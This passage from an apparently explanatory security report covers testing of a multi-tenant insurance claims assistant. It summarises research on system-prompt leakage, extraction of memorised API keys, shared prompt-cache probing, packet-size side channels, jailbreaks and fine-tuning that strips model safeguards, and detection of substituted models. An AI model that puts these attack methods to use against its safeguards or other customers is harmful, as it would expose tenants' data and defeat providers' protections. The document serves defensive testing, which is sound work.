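| Content from private documents | 4.7% |
| Developers' personal details | 2.9% |
| API keys and other access secrets | 1.6% |
| The platform's own defence rules | 0.8% |

The 1.6% is about 17 applications. One was a popular travel planner that leaked a mapping service key contained in its prompt, which is clearly a vulnerability.

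Opinions differ on how serious a leak is when the prompt contains no secrets. Alibaba and Baidu rated the reported leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities, while the other four platforms acknowledged them without a formal rating. OWASP included system prompt leakage in its 2025 list of top risks. A competitor could use a leaked prompt to copy the product, and an attacker could learn which tools and rules to target. Yang and colleagues cite a flaw in the programming agent Windsurf that let attackers use information from the prompt to abuse a poorly protected tool and read configuration files.

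The main fault in that case was the poorly protected tool. An attacker might have found it without the prompt, and a proper access check would have stopped the attack even if the attacker had read the prompt. Testers should therefore report an ordinary leaked prompt as a minor finding, and raise its severity only if they can show what an attacker could do with it.

A leaked prompt can do harm even if it contains no password. Suppose the insurer's prompt tells the assistant to recommend an inspection for repairs above £800. A garage that learns this can bill £790 to avoid inspection. It might also discover the threshold by submitting many invoices, but the leak reveals it immediately. The insurer should move the threshold into code, where it can also vary the amount or select some cheaper repairs for inspection at random.

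The insurer's testers can get much clearer evidence than Yang and colleagues could, because the insurer can show them the real prompt. They add a different invented sentence to each tenant's prompt, then search the answers that both tenants' test accounts receive for either sentence. A person should also read a sample of the answers, because the search would miss a translated or reworded leak.

No interface change reliably stops this leak. Yang and colleagues tested seven defences and found that extra instructions gave limited protection. Stronger methods, such as detecting leaked text in the output, made the applications less useful. They attribute the weakness of instructions to a shift in the model's attention from the developer's warning towards the attacker's question as the model starts its answer. Their own defence adds a trained sequence of numbers after the warning to keep the model's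 attention there. It requires access to the model's weights, so the insurer couldn't add it to a rented model.

### Keys memorised in training

Models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word. According to Zhou and colleagues, models memorise more as they get larger and as a passage appears more often in the data. Public code contains many API keys, so a model trained on it may learn some of them.

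Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, looked for such keys using only a model's written answers. This is difficult because models also generate fake strings that look just like keys. The researchers varied the surrounding code slightly, collected the target model's completions, and trained a small local model on those in the right format. They then generated many more candidates locally and discarded any with the wrong opening characters, length or alphabet. They also discarded candidates that were too repetitive, because real keys are close to random.

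These filters couldn't reliably tell real keys from invented ones. The researchers measured this on models they had deliberately trained on known keys. Under the conditions that worked best for most key types, only about 24% of the plausible Google keys and about 2% of the plausible OpenAI keys were real. In one comparison, the repetition filters raised the overall share of real keys from 6.2% to only 6.9%.

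For deployed models, the researchers also searched GitHub for each candidate key. They show six keys with public matches: three from a Qwen model, one from OpenAI's GPT-Codex 5.3 and two from Claude Haiku 4.5. A long random string has practically no chance of matching public code by accident, so these matches are strong evidence that the models had memorised the keys.

It is weaker evidence that anyone could use the keys. Zhao and colleagues didn't try them, for ethical reasons, so some may have been revoked. Others could be dummy keys from a tutorial, which a model is more likely to memorise because many programmers copy them. A thief could find a key that is still public by searching GitHub, so the model adds more danger when the owner has deleted the key from public code but never revoked it.

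To test its fine-tuning endpoint, the insurer can generate 20 random strings formatted like keys, put ten in a test training file and hold back the other ten. After training, the testers ask the model to complete the text around each string. If it reproduces planted strings but none of the others, it has memorised them. The testers should plant some strings once and others many times to see how much repetition matters.

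The insurer can reduce the risk by removing secrets and duplicate records before training. An output filter may catch strings that look like keys, but it can't remove them from the model. The insurer should revoke any real key that has entered a training file.

### Finding out whether a record was used in training

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Most methods rely on the fact that a model tends to predict text it was trained on slightly better than similar text it was not. The result can be sensitive even if the tester already has the record. For example, if the insurer had trained a model only on disputed claims, membership would reveal that a claim was disputed.

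The difference is usually too small to detect in pretraining data, the huge general collection that a model is trained on first. A model may process a record only once among trillions of tokens, and many records resemble others in the collection. For example, a model trained on thousands of similar insurance clauses can easily predict a standard one, whether or not it was trained on that particular copy.

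Zhou and colleagues cite a large evaluation in which attacks that try to detect whether a record was in the pretraining data did barely better than guessing. Many earlier successes came from flawed comparisons. For example, if the training records are all older than the others, a method can separate the two groups by recognising recent names and events, without detecting membership. The attacks usually need token probabilities, and none of the representative studies in the review tested them on a production service.

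Fine-tuning data is at greater risk because there is less of it and the model is often trained on it several times. The insurer's testers can invent 200 similar claims, choose 100 at random for training, and try to work out which ones were used. Choosing at random prevents a flawed comparison between claims that differ in other ways. Guessing would classify about 100 of the 200 correctly, so a score above 114 would be good evidence of a leak.

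Removing token probabilities from the API makes the attack harder. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to reduce the effect of any one record, puts a mathematical limit on what the model itself can reveal. But Zhou and colleagues warn that the surrounding system can undo this guarantee. If a filter blocks any answer that repeats training data, the caller can infer from a blocked answer that the text was in the data.

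### Shared prompt caches

Commercial services also commonly use prompt caching, the reuse of earlier computation that made Ibrahim and colleagues' local server respond faster. Customers who share a cache can check guesses about one another's prompts in the same way.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. They compared 250 response times for the second prompt with 250 for entirely new prompts, and accepted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache across users. At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported their results.

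*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) repeated the test on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no sharing between accounts that called the providers directly. This is evidence that Fireworks has improved since 2024. It is weaker evidence of a change at OpenAI, because Gu and colleagues had found sharing between organisations in an OpenAI embedding model, while Fahey tested a chat model that had already kept organisations apart in the earlier audit.

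The leak returned when customers went through OpenRouter, a gateway that sends many customers' requests to a provider under OpenRouter's own credentials. The provider treats them all as one customer, so they share a cache. Fahey found sharing between OpenRouter accounts at all three providers. Among requests that reported a count, 100% showed reuse at Groq but only 4.8% did at OpenAI. The sharing stopped when each account supplied its own provider key.

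The problem remained in 2026, when *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-source gateways, including LiteLLM, and found that none gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. With a shared credential, all five allowed cache reads between customers at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Among 28 heavily used models on OpenRouter, the paper found cache reads between accounts for 12, which carried 33.7% of the group's traffic. One model gave a clear negative result, on the one route tested. The other 15 were inconclusive or untested, so the true share could be higher.

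The insurer has the same arrangement, because both client companies' questions reach the provider under one key. On a large gateway, a cache hit shows only that some customer sent the text. The insurer has just two tenants, so a cache hit would tell the car-hire firm that the haulage firm had sent it.

The text has to match from the beginning, and many services cache only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens. The insurer's system prompt might supply most of that length, but its presence in the cache reveals nothing private. The greater risk is that the car-hire firm obtains a long letter and confirms that a haulage handler recently pasted it into the assistant.

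Recovering unknown text is much harder. Sun and colleagues recovered eight unknown words in a row on one real service by testing possible continuations, but they had limited each word to four known options. This took 258 requests, including control tests. With 2,048 options per word, the same method would need 98,370 requests. Some services also report cache use only in blocks of 128 tokens, which hides most single-word matches. An attacker might therefore fill in a short blank in a known form, but would have little chance of reconstructing a medical report.

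Testers can check for sharing with two consenting accounts and four requests. They write a long random text, P, and an unrelated text, Q, and read the number of cached tokens that the API reports:

| Request | Cached tokens if the accounts are separate | Cached tokens if they share a cache |
|---|---|---|
| Car-hire account sends P | 0 | 0 |
| Haulage account sends P | 0 | Many |
| Car-hire account sends P again | Many | Many |
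| Haulage account sends Q | 0 | 0 |

The third request is a positive control. If its response reports no cached tokens, the cache may not have stored P, and the test is inconclusive. The fourth checks whether the service reports reuse for every request. The testers should repeat the test for each model and fallback route, since Sun and colleagues found that one path through a gateway could separate customers while another did not.

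If the API doesn't report cached tokens, testers have to compare response times, which takes hundreds of requests and can give misleading results. In one of Fahey's tests, cached prompts at Groq took longer on average than new ones. Leaving out the token count therefore makes an attack harder, but response times may still reveal a match.

Giving each client a separate cache domain at the provider closes the leak. Anthropic's direct API separates caches by workspace, and one organisation can have up to 100 workspaces, so the insurer could easily give each client its own workspace. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, which is harder to arrange because a customer can't buy another organisation through its account. A gateway with thousands of customers would run out of separate domains at either provider.

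Such a gateway could instead attach a secret label, derived from the customer's identity, to each request. Sun and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's cache-routing field. In all three trials, the label stopped cache reuse between customers and still allowed it within each customer's own requests. But OpenAI provides the field to direct traffic and doesn't promise that it will keep customers apart, so the gateway's operator would have to keep testing that it does.

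Separation also costs money, because customers no longer share the cached computation for a common system prompt. In the researchers' simulation, complete separation more than doubled the cost. Sharing only the public opening text added 1.7–2.5%.

### Packet sizes

Encryption hides the words of an answer from someone watching the network, but not the size of each packet. Many assistants display an answer as the model writes it. If the service sends each token in its own packet, the packet sizes reveal the length of each token in order. "Paid" and "rejected", for example, would look different to the observer.

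Zhou and colleagues describe a 2024 attack that trained a model to guess answers from these lengths. It reconstructed 29% of the responses from commercial assistants and identified the topic of 55%. Unlike the cache attack, it requires a position on the victim's network path, such as control of the Wi-Fi a handler uses. These figures are for services as they were then, so they don't measure how much any particular service leaks now.

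The insurer's testers can record the encrypted traffic of two consenting test accounts while the assistant gives planted answers with known wording. They use one account's traffic to work out how packet size relates to token length, then use only the packet sizes to try to identify which of several planted answers the other account received. They should test the handler's connection to the insurer separately from the insurer's connection to its provider, because each may package the answer differently.

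The service can weaken the signal by sending several tokens together, though this makes the display less smooth. Padding every packet to the same size hides the individual token lengths but still reveals the number of packets. To hide the number too, the service can wait for the full answer and pad it to one of a few standard sizes. A handler who asks whether a claim has been paid would hardly notice the wait, so the insurer could do this for short answers and stream only the long ones.

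## Policy breaches, fine-tuning abuse and undisclosed model substitution

An assistant can give a quick, well-written answer and still fall short of what the insurer promised its clients or bought from its provider. No error message appears when the model answers a request that its usage policy forbids, when someone has removed its safeguards by fine-tuning, or when the answer comes from a cheaper model than the one billed.

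### When a policy breach is a security finding

Zhou and colleagues treat policy compliance as a security property, because the provider promises that the model will refuse certain requests and some users try to get around those refusals. But not every bad answer is a security finding. If the assistant wrongly tells a handler that a policy covers hail damage, the insurer has a quality problem, because nobody has attacked the system. If a handler can get the assistant to write a convincing forged repair invoice, that belongs in the penetration test report, because the handler has defeated a safeguard and gained something harmful.

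The same wrong answer can fall into either category, depending on the circumstances. One criterion in the OWASP AI Exchange is whether a misleading statement, such as a price quoted by a chatbot, would legally bind the company. If the insurer opened the assistant to claimants, and a claimant could reliably get it to confirm cover that didn't exist, the hail answer would become a security finding. For dangerous content, the criteria also include the audience and how easily it could find the same material elsewhere. A useful test is whether someone can cause the behaviour on purpose and use it for gain or to harm somebody.

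OpenAI's *Safety checks* warns that repeated policy violations can also lead to a whole organisation losing access. The insurer's two clients share one provider account, so violations by a handler at the car-hire firm could cause the haulage firm to lose its assistant. If the developer labels each user's requests with a separate identifier, OpenAI can block one end user instead of the whole organisation. Testers can check that the gateway sends a different identifier for each handler, and that a blocked handler can't open a new account.

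The AI Exchange tells testers to send their attacks through the system's own API, with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and filters as in production. Testing the bare model can overstate or understate the risk. The insurer's output filter might stop a forged invoice that the bare model would write, while a system prompt telling the assistant to draft any document a handler needs might weaken a refusal the bare model would give. A second run without the filter is still useful because it shows whether the filter is the only thing preventing the breach.

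Zhou and colleagues cite research that traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses. A model's training to be helpful can conflict with its training to refuse, and its safety training covers fewer kinds of text than its general training. They also cite a study of 212 malicious services on underground markets. These services either used jailbreaks on public model APIs or ran uncensored models. The insurer's testers can check whether its safeguards work without producing dangerous text. With the provider's approval, they can send a request that the policy clearly forbids but whose answer would be harmless, such as one for a forged invoice from an invented garage.

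### Training the safeguards away

Fine-tuning gives a customer a more lasting way round a model's refusals. In 2023, according to Zhou and colleagues, researchers removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning API with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. The researchers also found that harmless training data weakened the safeguards, so a customer can weaken them by accident. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI (2024), concluded that offering a fine-tuning API brings a closed model's risk much closer to that of a model whose weights anyone can download.

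Providers now check both the training data and the finished model. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports that OpenAI rejected a whole fine-tuning job if its filter flagged a single example. After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories of harm and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning*. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes similar checks before and after training, for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. Customers can't change these thresholds. *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automated classifiers that look for misuse of AWS's customised Nova Forge models once they are in service.

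Independent researchers have repeatedly got past such checks. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) used commercial services to fine-tune models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, producing versions that answered nearly any harmful request. OpenAI and AWS, which hosted the Anthropic model, screened the training jobs, but Google's Vertex AI did not. Three of the four OpenAI models tested for general knowledge scored about the same as before fine-tuning, so removing the safeguards didn't necessarily make a model less capable.

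These results describe older models, including Claude 3 Haiku, and the screening in place at the time, but later papers report similar findings. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) concludes that content classifiers alone are insufficient when an adversary can fine-tune the model. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on GPT-4 that defeated a combination of data screening, added safety examples, tests of the finished model and a filter on its answers.

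One reason is that many filters judge each training example or answer separately. *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) shows that a fine-tuning attack can succeed even when no single item looks suspicious. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets tested. In one dataset, the filter flagged some ordinary examples and missed every adversarial one.

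*No, of Course I Can!* (2025) reports that OpenAI blocked openly harmful training data but let a less obvious attack through. The company treated the bypass as a security flaw and paid a bug bounty for it.

OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It closed the service to new organisations on 7 May 2026 and, on 2 July, to existing organisations that weren't using a fine-tuned model. Remaining customers can't start fine-tuning jobs after 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base model, which for GPT-4.1 is due on 14 January. Other providers still offer fine-tuning, sometimes with restricted access, as with the GPT-5 service that Microsoft (2026) announced in May.

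### What a tester can check in a fine-tuning service

Under the access matrix, only administrators may start a training job. A handler might still influence one through the files endpoint, for instance by replacing a training file after an administrator has approved it. The testers can approve a harmless file, try to change it from a handler's account, and check that the job either uses the approved version or stops.

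The testers also need to check who can use the fine-tuned model. A training job may save several checkpoints, which are working copies of the model from different stages of training. OpenAI keeps the checkpoints from the last three passes through the data, and its *Fine Tuning* reference lists separate permissions for each. The testers should call every checkpoint from all four accounts, including while the safety tests are still running. Microsoft makes a checkpoint available when a customer pauses a job, but only after a safety evaluation. On any service that lets customers pause jobs, the testers can check whether pausing lets them avoid this evaluation.

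The provider's safety tests don't cover the insurer's own rules. If somebody slips claims into the training file in which the assistant always approves one garage's invoices, the resulting model might still pass OpenAI's tests in all 13 categories, because none of its answers is violent, hateful or obviously illegal. The insurer's testers can train a test copy to favour an invented garage and see whether the insurer's release checks detect it.

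Those checks should run again after every training job and compare the new model with the old one on the same forbidden requests and ordinary claims, because a previous pass is weak evidence that the next model will pass. A customer reported on OpenAI's developer forum, in the post *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, that a dataset which had once passed now failed with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again.

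### Comparing two samples of answers

A provider that promises one model can save money by running another, or a compressed version of the same one. Zhou and colleagues define service integrity with two conditions. For every request x:

D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε and c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

S is the service that actually answers, and M\* is the model in the contract. D measures the distance between the answers each tends to give, and ε allows for harmless numerical differences. In the second condition, c is the bill, τ is the number of tokens the service used, and π is the published price for that many tokens.

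Model equality testing checks the first condition statistically, because a model words its answers differently each time and one unusual answer proves little. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect many answers from both the service and a trusted copy of the model, then test whether the two samples could have come from the same source.

Their preferred measure counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character or token. If A is the average count, then leaving out a scaling factor:

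distance = A(reference, reference) + A(service, service) − 2 × A(reference, service)

When both sources run the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. Suppose two reference answers match at 60 positions on average, two service answers at 64, and one of each at 50. The distance is 60 + 64 − (2 × 50) = 24. To judge whether 24 is large, the tester mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two groups, calculates the distance again, and repeats this 1,000 times. If only 3 of the random splits give 24 or more, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

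In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as watermarking (hidden patterns in the text) and quantisation (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory). It detected the mildest quantisation much less often. It detected every complete change of model except between close relatives in the Llama family, where it succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

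Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies in summer 2024, at less than $1 per test. All offered Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes, so the researchers had a trusted copy for comparison. Eleven endpoints differed from that copy. At the 1% significance level used, chance alone would probably have flagged at most one. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, while those from Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. According to the paper, no tested company saw the results before publication.

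Quantisation, a watermark or a wrong setting could also change a model's answers, so a failed test doesn't prove that the company swapped the model. The difference can still be large. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

*DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The method ranks that answer against about 100 answers from a local copy of the model, and it needs the local copy's token probabilities. It too works only when the tester has the weights.

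### Resellers of closed models

Nobody outside the company has trusted weights for a closed model such as GPT-6 or Claude. A customer who buys access through a reseller can use the official API as the reference instead, as several audits did in 2026.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without disclosing where it comes from. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested three popular ones, covering 24 endpoints. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed a fingerprint test, which matches a model's answers to a library of known models. On local endpoints whose true model they knew, this test wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, while an equality test wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%.

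Some of the failures look like cost-cutting, such as a supposed GPT-5 whose answers most resembled a small open model's. But in four of the eleven, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one sold, which cost-cutting is unlikely to explain. The most striking problem did not show up in the fingerprint test, which identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three resellers. The model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 83.82% through Google. Testers assessing whether a reseller is good enough should therefore include the customer's own tasks.

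*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the most recent audit, covered 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The researchers chose 25 questions per model that the official version usually got right and cheaper models often got wrong, asked each question five times, and compared the scores. Seven of the ten low-price resellers and two of the other ten differed from the official service on at least one model. One scored 41% on the Opus questions, compared with 100% for the official API.

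With ten resellers in each group, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and the sample wasn't random. A low price is a reason to check a reseller, but paying full price doesn't guarantee getting the advertised model. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, 7 of the 35 combinations of reseller and model had gained or lost a flag. One full-price reseller that had initially matched the official Astra now scored 25 percentage points lower. Some of its answers denied that recent events had happened, while other answers to the same questions were right, as if some requests were going to an older model.

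*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this partial replacement "routing dilution" and proposes estimating, before an audit starts, how many queries it will need. That number can be large when the substitute is similar to the model it replaces. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, their test always detected the substitution when Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied 25% of the supposed Astra answers. When the cheaper GPT-6 Luna supplied 25%, the test detected it only 4% of the time, rising to 77.7% when Luna supplied half.

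Wu and colleagues built on *KBF* (2026), which also uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. In its own evaluation, KBF detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons. With so few honest comparisons, that result is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 17%.

A repeated difference in scores can have a cause other than model substitution. In an early pilot, removing one instruction about refusals coincided with Opus's score rising from 6 to 20 out of 40. A reseller that adds its own instructions could lower the score without changing the model. A report should state the measured difference and list substitution as one possible explanation.

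The insurer buys directly from its provider but acts as a reseller to the car-hire and haulage firms. If its main model fails, its gateway may fall back to a cheaper one. The testers can make the main model unavailable to a test tenant, ask a question, and check whether the model that replied is correctly named in the answer, the log and the bill. Here the insurer doesn't need statistics to identify the model, because it controls the gateway and can look up which model it called.

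### What the equality test can't verify

Comparing a reseller's API with the official one shows whether the two match, but not whether the official API runs the model its owner advertises, because the owner supplies both the model and the claim. Rerunning the insurer's fixed set of prompts might reveal a change, but not which model was running before or after it. A match also covers only the prompts tested, and a dishonest provider could recognise those prompts and handle them differently.

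Billing is a separate problem, since two services could give identical answers and charge different amounts. Wu and colleagues found five resellers that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. One question that the official API counted as 36 tokens appeared as about 4,400. They could check the account balance at only one of these resellers, and it had charged for the extra tokens. The reseller may have added a long hidden prompt or inflated the count. Customers can spot such a surplus because they know what text they sent.

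Customers can't make this comparison when the reasoning is hidden. One call shown in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) used 2,624 reasoning tokens that the customer paid for but couldn't see. A provider could report tokens that the model never produced, or make the model reason for longer than necessary. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) counts both as token inflation. In the second case the token count would be accurate, so even publishing the reasoning wouldn't show whether the price was fair.

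*CoIn* (2025) proposes that providers supply a cryptographic fingerprint of each hidden token, so that customers can check the count without reading the text. But this relies on the provider to create the fingerprints, and *Token Inflation* (2026), which examined three auditing schemes, found that a dishonest provider could exploit this kind of dependence. In the most permissive setting, a provider could inflate hidden reasoning by an average of 1,469% without detection, turning an honest $100 bill into about $1,569. The paper shows that this fraud is possible but presents no evidence that any provider has committed it.

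A sound audit needs evidence that the provider can't alter, such as a certificate from secure hardware, a mathematical proof of the computation, or a third party's rerun of the request. According to Zhou and colleagues, one proof system handles models with up to 13 billion parameters but takes up to 15 minutes per proof. They also say that customers can't adopt any of the hardware or cryptographic protections without the provider's cooperation.

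Until a provider offers such evidence, the insurer can record how many hidden tokens it is billed for on its fixed set of 100 prompts. If the average rose from 3,000 to 7,000 while the answers stayed the same, the insurer would have good reason to ask the provider why, although a legitimate model update could have the same effect.

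## Which test methods find which failures

The insurer can't pay for every check described so far, so it needs to know which methods find the most flaws for the money. It could find out by running a trial in which somebody plants ten flaws in a copy of the claims assistant, such as a file endpoint that skips the ownership check, a key in a log and a document search that ignores the tenant. Two teams using different methods then get the same accounts and information, and three days each. A team's recall is the share of planted flaws it finds, and its precision is the share of its reported findings that are real.

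A team can raise its recall by reporting almost everything. If one team reports ten findings, eight of them planted flaws, and another reports 60, nine of them planted, the second has slightly better recall. But the developers then have to check its 51 other reports, because a real system also contains flaws that nobody planted.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, so good evidence also includes results from production systems. Nobody has a full list of a production system's flaws, so a study can measure precision on one but only estimate recall. None of the studies below combines known flaws, equal time and access, a count of false alarms and results from production systems.

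### Recorded incidents and practitioners' priorities

Public records of past failures can also help testers set priorities. For the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, OWASP compared practitioners' votes with such records for the first time. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, 6,639 of which had enough detail for its classifiers to sort. The vote counted for about 75% of the final ranking and the incidents for about 25%, because the project leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgement.

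RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026) reports that prompt injection came first in the vote but twelfth in the incident record. It finished first in the final ranking, but a weighted average of the two positions would not have put it there. Prompt injection would have scored 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, behind a risk that came second on both counts and scored 2. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the vote and the incident record fully matched on sensitive information disclosure, which finished second. OWASP therefore probably combined underlying scores, or made some allowance for prompt injection.

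OWASP attributes the gap to under-recording. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes its argument that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. RockCyber adds that a CVE entry describes a flaw in a particular version of a product. When a model follows instructions in a doctored invoice, there is no faulty version to name, and often no vendor agrees that anything is broken.

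Those two arguments have different consequences for the insurer. Losses from prompt injection are low if defences stop most attacks, and would rise if companies relaxed those defences. But if attacks succeed and nobody records them, losses are already higher than one would expect from the number of recorded incidents.

The rival explanation is that few attackers have yet found a way to profit from prompt injection. Google scanned an archive of public web pages for planted instructions and found mostly experiments and pranks by individual site owners, who hadn't used the advanced techniques in published research. Detections that Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and SecurityWeek reports that the researchers expect such attacks to grow in scale and complexity. The archive leaves out major social media sites, and a scan of web pages can't find instructions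 planted in emailed documents, such as an invoice from a garage.

The incident count can't settle the matter. Three of its four sources (CVE, GitHub's security advisories and the OSV database) list flaws in software whether or not anyone exploited them, so the 6,639 incidents aren't 6,639 losses. Other evidence could separate the explanations:

| Evidence to collect | Expected if incidents go unrecorded | Expected if real losses are few |
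|---|---|---|
| The first cause of each data leak in a sample of recorded incidents | Injected text started many of them | Injected text started few of them |
| Claims paid by cyber insurers | Injection causes a larger share of losses than of recorded incidents | Injection causes a similarly small share |
| Decoy assistants with fake payment tools and no filters | Frequent, serious attempts | Few attempts, mostly pranks |
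| Losses at similar companies with strong and weak defences | The weakly defended companies lose much more | Both groups lose little |

The vote is also weak evidence. RockCyber reports that roughly 29 practitioners were surveyed, although OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of experts with contributing to the edition. RockCyber measures the agreement between the vote and the incidents at a Cohen's kappa of 0.20, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be moderate or no better than chance.

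Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom among voters but near the top in the incident record, and it finished seventh. The insurer should expect wrong dates and amounts in its claim summaries, but most of these are quality problems for ordinary testing to catch.

RockCyber recommends spending first on risks where the vote and the incidents agree, then adjusting for the company's own exposure. According to Invicti, those risks are sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which the insurer's access matrix and tool-call tests already cover. RockCyber's advice is sensible for the risks the list ranks, but none of the ten entries is devoted to access control between tenants or to leaked keys, so the insurer can't use the list to divide its whole budget.

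### What researchers have studied

Research on hosted models also concentrates on model behaviour. Zhou and colleagues classified 120 studies by the security goal each addressed, and 53 of them (44.2%) concerned behaviour, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. Only 16 (13.3%) concerned service integrity, availability and cost, or accountability. The real imbalance is probably greater, because the researchers took only a representative sample of the work on behaviour but tried to collect everything on the neglected goals.

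Some of the neglected attacks work well. In one study that Zhou and colleagues describe, decoy puzzles planted in retrieved documents slowed reasoning models by up to 46 times on one set of questions without changing their answers. Yet none of the 50 defences in the collection addresses cost. Public benchmarks almost exclusively cover jailbreaks and injection. None cover side channels, service integrity or cost attacks, so testers have no shared test cases for comparing tools that find runaway bills.

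The evidence about attacks is also more realistic than that about defences. Of the 70 attack and measurement studies, 45 (64.3%) included a production service, compared with 15 of the 50 defence studies (30%). Only five of the 20 defences of model behaviour had undergone a full adaptive evaluation, in which attackers change their methods to get past the defence. When a vendor says its filter blocks nearly every attack, the insurer should ask which model the vendor tested and whether the attackers knew about the filter.

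Few studies resemble a penetration test, which looks for combinations of weaknesses. Only seven of the 120 covered more than one layer of the service, and each of those addressed only one security goal.

### Manual tests with several identities

The clearest measurement of testing with two sets of credentials comes from Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama's work on local model servers. They saved a conversation using one client's key and restored it using another's in all 200 trials. Gu, Li and colleagues audited production services from 17 providers and, using two accounts, found shared prompt caches at seven. Both studies used controls that made false alarms unlikely.

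These results show that the method is very reliable once testers have chosen the right object to test, but not how often testers would think to check saved conversations or prompt caches. Measuring that would require planting ownership flaws in many types of object and giving the system to testers who didn't know where the flaws were.

The remaining evidence is individual cases, such as the LiteLLM flaws that let users expand their own permissions. A published case shows that a method can find a flaw, but not how often it misses similar ones, because nobody publishes the tests that missed them.

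Ibrahim and colleagues' study also allows a comparison with fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. The comparison is rough because the two tests covered different parts of the software. Their 12 million fuzzing runs found nothing wrong with the code that loads models, while the first request with a second key exposed the missing ownership check. A server that returns the wrong company's conversation doesn't crash, so a fuzzer that only watches for crashes would have missed this flaw even if it had tested the affected code.

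### Ordinary scanners

The August 2026 review *Agentic Security* assessed ten tools for use without a human operator, including scanners for source code, web applications and secrets. Its researchers build and run Inspectra, an AI penetration-testing platform for customers, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They found that a web scanner can finish successfully without testing any page behind the login.

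The review attributes the problem to tools that are poorly suited to running unattended. ZAP, a free scanner, splits its login configuration into five settings, and an error in any of them can leave it signed out while its traffic looks normal. All five of the insurer's endpoints require credentials, so a signed-out scan would test almost nothing and might report no flaws. The review recommends having a browser-automation tool log in and pass the scanner a list of authenticated addresses, though multi-factor login can prevent this from working too. An API that accepts a key with each request is simpler to scan, but testers should still confirm that the scanner received a planted file before they trust a report of no flaws.

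Source-code scanners have better measurements. *RealVuln* (2026) compared rule-based tools, general language models and specialised scanners on 26 code repositories. It ranked them by F3, which combines precision P and recall R:

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

This formula counts a missed flaw nine times as heavily as a false alarm. Most scanners built on AI agents scored two to three times as high as the rule-based tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest among the general models, with 51.7 out of 100, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 51.0. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.7, partly because it finished only 19 of the 26 repositories.

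One specialised agent had a precision of 60.5%, so anyone who saw only its reports would have thought it fairly good. But it scored only 8.4, which implies that it found roughly 8% of the flaws. It examined only three to five threat categories in each repository.

*RealVuln* uses real code and counts both misses and false alarms, so it meets more of the requirements than most studies here. But it doesn't test running services. A source-code scanner can't detect that the insurer has given the assistant's service account access to every claim if an administrator set that permission in the database.

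*Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) reached a much more negative conclusion. It tested three open models on 224 files and found many false alarms and very low accuracy. It scored the models against the results of Bandit, a rule-based scanner, so a real flaw that Bandit had missed would count against the model that found it. Two of the models reported possible flaws that the study couldn't confirm for this reason. The two papers used different models and scored them against different references, and *RealVuln* is the better guide to what leading models can do.

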